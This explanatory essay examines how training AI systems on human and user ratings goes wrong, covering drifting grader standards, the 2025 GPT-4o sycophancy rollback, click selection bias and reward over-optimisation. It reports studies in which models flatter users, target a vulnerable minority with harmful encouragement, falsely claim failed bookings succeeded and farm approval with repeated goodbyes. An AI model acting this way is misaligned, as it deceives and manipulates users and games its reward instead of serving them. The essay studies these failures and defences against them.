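Research on language models supports the broader idea that people's standards change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers kept changing their grading criteria as they looked at a model's outputs, and warns that replacing the model can change the criteria again. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts who had already written criteria tended to add ones about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. That paper leaves open whether the experts had changed their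 standards or were reacting to the particular examples. Neither finding shows that people's rating of the same answer changes from good to bad because the model has improved.

Work on comparisons uses a related idea with a different reference point. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) cites evidence that people's choices between two stretches of behaviour depend more on how far each falls short of the best possible decisions than on the total reward it earns. The best possible decisions don't change as a model learns, so these judgements would go out of date more slowly. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that training can still go wrong if it ignores which behaviour produced the examples, so its method adds that information to the labels. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)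 accepts the 2017 finding for human trainers but doesn't treat it as established for other kinds of signal.

### Moderators who grade an AI for months

None of these experiments followed moderators over months, so applying the dog experiment to them is an inference. The effect should be stronger among staff who see the AI's decisions every day and know its weaknesses than among crowdworkers who judge a single decision without knowing which version of the model made it.

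Suppose the AI removes most friendly teasing in January. In March it starts hiding such comments behind a warning instead, and its graders, relieved that the comments are no longer removed, label this good. By September it leaves most of them up, and the graders label the occasional warning bad. If a reward model were trained on both sets of labels, the raters would appear to disagree about warnings in its training data, although they all agreed at any given time. A reward model trained only on the March labels would push the September model back towards warnings.

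Moderation labels can also shift without any change in the AI. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, found that the order in which annotators see items affects their judgements. According to an abstract in Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), annotators were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive if it came later in a batch of 50.

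As the AI improves, its bad decisions become rarer, which may also change how graders judge the rest. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people widened their idea of mental illness slightly when clear symptoms became less common. Graders might likewise begin to call middling decisions bad. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous cells, notes that rarity typically makes people more reluctant to report a target. It adds that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right, so a platform can't safely assume that graders will become either stricter or more lenient.

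Mixing old decisions into the queue, with the date and model version hidden, can measure how far graders' standards have shifted. If graders called 60% of 200 old decisions good in March and only 45% of them good in September, their standard has become stricter. The model behind the 2020 hate speech scale, which estimates each rater's severity, could estimate a separate severity for each rater in each month. However, one number per month would miss a shift that affects only teasing, so the old decisions need to cover each common type of comment.

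A clearer reference point may prevent some of the shift. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), 18 people rated a robot making tea on a scale from 0 to 100, while another 18 estimated how much of the task it had completed. In one run, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. By the last step, the ratings averaged 91, almost the same as for a perfect run, while the completion estimates averaged 23. Completion estimates also varied less between people in that run (standard deviation 15.6 against 28.3) and took no more effort to give. A moderation decision has no completion percentage, but graders could compare it with a written rule and a fixed set of example decisions.

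Graders could also compare two decisions about the same comment. If their feedback follows the advantage formula, the expectation V(s) cancels:

A(s, a₁) − A(s, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

Labelling each decision separately as good, neutral or bad can lose this difference through rounding. When the AI leaves up only 20% of teasing comments, leaving one up has an advantage of +0.8 and hiding it +0.3, and a grader might label both decisions good. If the same grader had to choose between them, they would prefer leaving the comment up, whether the AI was at its January or its September standard.

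## The GPT-4o update: user ratings as a reward

Chatbot users rate an answer only when they feel like it, unlike the trainers in the dog experiment, who watched every step. In April 2025, OpenAI made such ratings part of the reward for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Several changes at once

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when the model should correct or question them. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.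 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

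For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one. Two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.4 higher, and each has a weight of 0.3. Either signal alone adds 0.12 in favour of flattery, so the candid reply still scores higher overall. Together they add 0.24, and the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but testing these two signals separately would not have revealed the problem.

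Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some evidence of one. It tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

It is less clear how new the use of thumbs feedback was. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI mentions it as an ordinary part of shaping the model and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account describes thumbs feedback as an addition.

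### Why the tests missed it

The results of OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

That result was weak evidence of better answers, because OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test even if its answers haven't improved.

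Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their testing. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable numbers and launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows its title from OpenAI's account, considers the decision to launch the biggest mistake of the episode.

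OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

### Who clicks, and who doesn't

When a developer stores a missing click as 0, turns that users didn't rate are labeled Neutral, which becomes by far the most common label. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), programmers using a chat tool rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of *BlenderBot 3* (2022), an experimental public chatbot, rated about 7%.

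Neither of OpenAI's accounts explains how training treated replies without a click. A developer who counts them as neutral or leaves them out is assuming that people who click resemble people who don't. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfied users often leave no feedback, and that some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

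Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 candid replies and 10,000 flattering ones to people who ask about their plans. The candid replies satisfy more people, but some users like the flattery so much that they are three times as likely to click a rating.

| | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 70 (1% of the satisfied) | 180 (3% of the satisfied) |
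| Thumbs-down | 60 (2% of the dissatisfied) | 80 (2% of the dissatisfied) |
| Average reward, silence as 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of clicks | 54% | 69% |
| Average reward if everyone clicked | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Flattering replies receive ten times the reward of candid ones when silence counts as neutral, and they still rank higher when silent users are left out. Collecting ten times as many conversations would only estimate the same misleading numbers more precisely.

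*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a partial remedy: calculate the share of positive clicks within each topic, then weight each topic by its share of all conversations. Suppose programming makes up 80% of conversations but only half of the clicks, and personal advice makes up the rest. If 60% of the clicks on programming and 90% of those on personal advice are positive, the raw approval rate is 75% and the corrected rate is 66%. The method assumes that, within a topic, users are equally likely to rate good and bad replies. The earlier invented example breaks that assumption, so the correction would leave its numbers unchanged. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would be a better check, provided most of them answer.

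### When more reward means worse answers

Even a fair measure of user satisfaction is only a proxy for answer quality, and optimising too hard for a proxy can make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

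When the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the best, the true score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. α describes the early gains and β how fast they reverse. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers (d = 2) raises the true score by 1, while picking the best of about 22,000 (d = 3) raises it by only 0.75.

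Random error in the small reward model can't fully explain the fall, because in the simplest case it slows the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not cure it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a cap of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

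√min(log M, K)

The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely even with noisy labels. It implies that adding labels only slowly increases how far the model can safely be optimized. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million only doubles log M, so the model can move twice as far by KL divergence, for a gain about 41% larger.

### Hearts and goodbyes

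Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply from Meta's chatbot a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of replies got one, and all the others counted as 0. They then added this prediction to rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

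| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Because users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had been pleasant.

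The reward model predicted user ratings well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, a difference that hearts hardly reflect.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A model can also learn that different users reward different things. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Some users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background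 and encourage them, while it advised everyone else properly.

This happens because giving each group the replies it likes earns the highest average reward. Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice, 2% prefer encouragement, and each user rates the kind of reply they like 1 and the other kind −1. Sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. Treating the two groups differently earns 1, which is only 0.04 more than sound advice for everyone, so the difference would barely show on a chart of average satisfaction.

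In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the trained models.

These experiments used simulated users designed to be exploitable, so the results don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. They do show that a model can learn the behaviour even when only a small minority of users reward it.

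### Unreliable labels, and reliable labels of the wrong thing

Some user ratings are unreliable. Crowdworkers who reviewed ratings of *BlenderBot 3* agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Collecting several ratings per reply would average out many of the errors.

Flattery is a different problem, because users may sincerely and consistently prefer it. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this source of over-optimisation, the gap between what people label and what they really want. Suppose a candid reply deserves 0.5 and a flattering one 0.3, but flattery lifts every rater's score by 0.3, so the flattering reply averages 0.6. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, collecting more ratings makes the wrong ranking more likely. The flattering reply comes out ahead 55% of the time with one rating of each reply, 88% of the time with 100, and almost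 always with 1,000.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found such a preference in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

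Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or writing messages for them to send to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's words or judgements, and these users often expressed regret. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal a mistake that the user has noticed, but not a false belief that the user still holds.

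Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from human ratings in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from comparisons between answers. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But the models learned from prepared pairs of answers, so the result doesn't rule out that a reward built from live users' clicks increases sycophancy.

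Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement depends on who rates the answers. In three datasets of human comparisons, the preference was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was justified. But when users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Annotators recruited in five countries for a dataset about differing values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2 points. Using different raters, or asking a different question, can therefore correct an error that adding more of the same raters would only confirm.

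### A moderator that needs users' approval

None of these studies trained an AI moderator on the approval of the people it moderates, so this example is an inference. Suppose the moderator handles insulting comments and receives −1 for each thumbs-down. When it removes a comment, 30% of authors give a thumbs-down. When it leaves one up, 5% of the people insulted do, since many never see the comment or have stopped reading. Removal then earns −0.30 on average and leaving the insult up earns −0.05, so the moderator would learn to leave insults up. Qwen's chatbot failed in the opposite way, refusing almost everything because its reward measured only safety.

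Meta's experiment offers some support. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data helped only marginally. The results of Williams and colleagues suggest that a moderator could also learn which users complain and enforce the rules only against the others. A platform would see fewer complaints and might take this for success.

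### Defences

Combining several rewards helps, but the weights matter. In Meta's test, a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased them with a small loss of helpfulness and no obvious tricks, but a weight of 0.3 did not achieve this. OpenAI also combined several signals, and the new ones together outweighed the main one. Han and colleagues suggest counting a predicted heart only if the reply is helpful enough, so that charm can't make up for a bad answer, but they haven't tested this.

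When OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, it had delayed judgements in mind. The regret in Sharma and colleagues' data suggests that some users would later revise their ratings. But the usefulness of a delayed judgement depends largely on what it measures. Whether people come back is a poor measure, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. In Meta's data, users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to stay. Asking users a month later whether the advice worked would be more informative, but none of these studies used such answers as a reward.

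Expert audits have the most encouraging record, as long as the experts' verdicts stay out of the reward and can stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, which made responses that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own models, and they don't separate the audits' effect from that of other changes in training.

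An audit can still miss behaviour aimed at a few people. If a model manipulates 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, so auditors should also sample vulnerable groups separately. Automated auditors are less dependable. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm.

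Developers can also limit how far a model drifts from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing drift worked much like stopping training early and did not give better answers at the same distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests raising the limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But these limits usually apply to the average drift across all prompts. A model that changes drastically for 2% of users, with a KL divergence of 10, and not at all for the rest has an average of only 0.2. To detect such changes, developers would need to measure drift separately for different groups of users and kinds of request. Limiting drift also preserves any sycophancy in the starting model, which is where most of the sycophancy came from in the models that Yang and colleagues tested.
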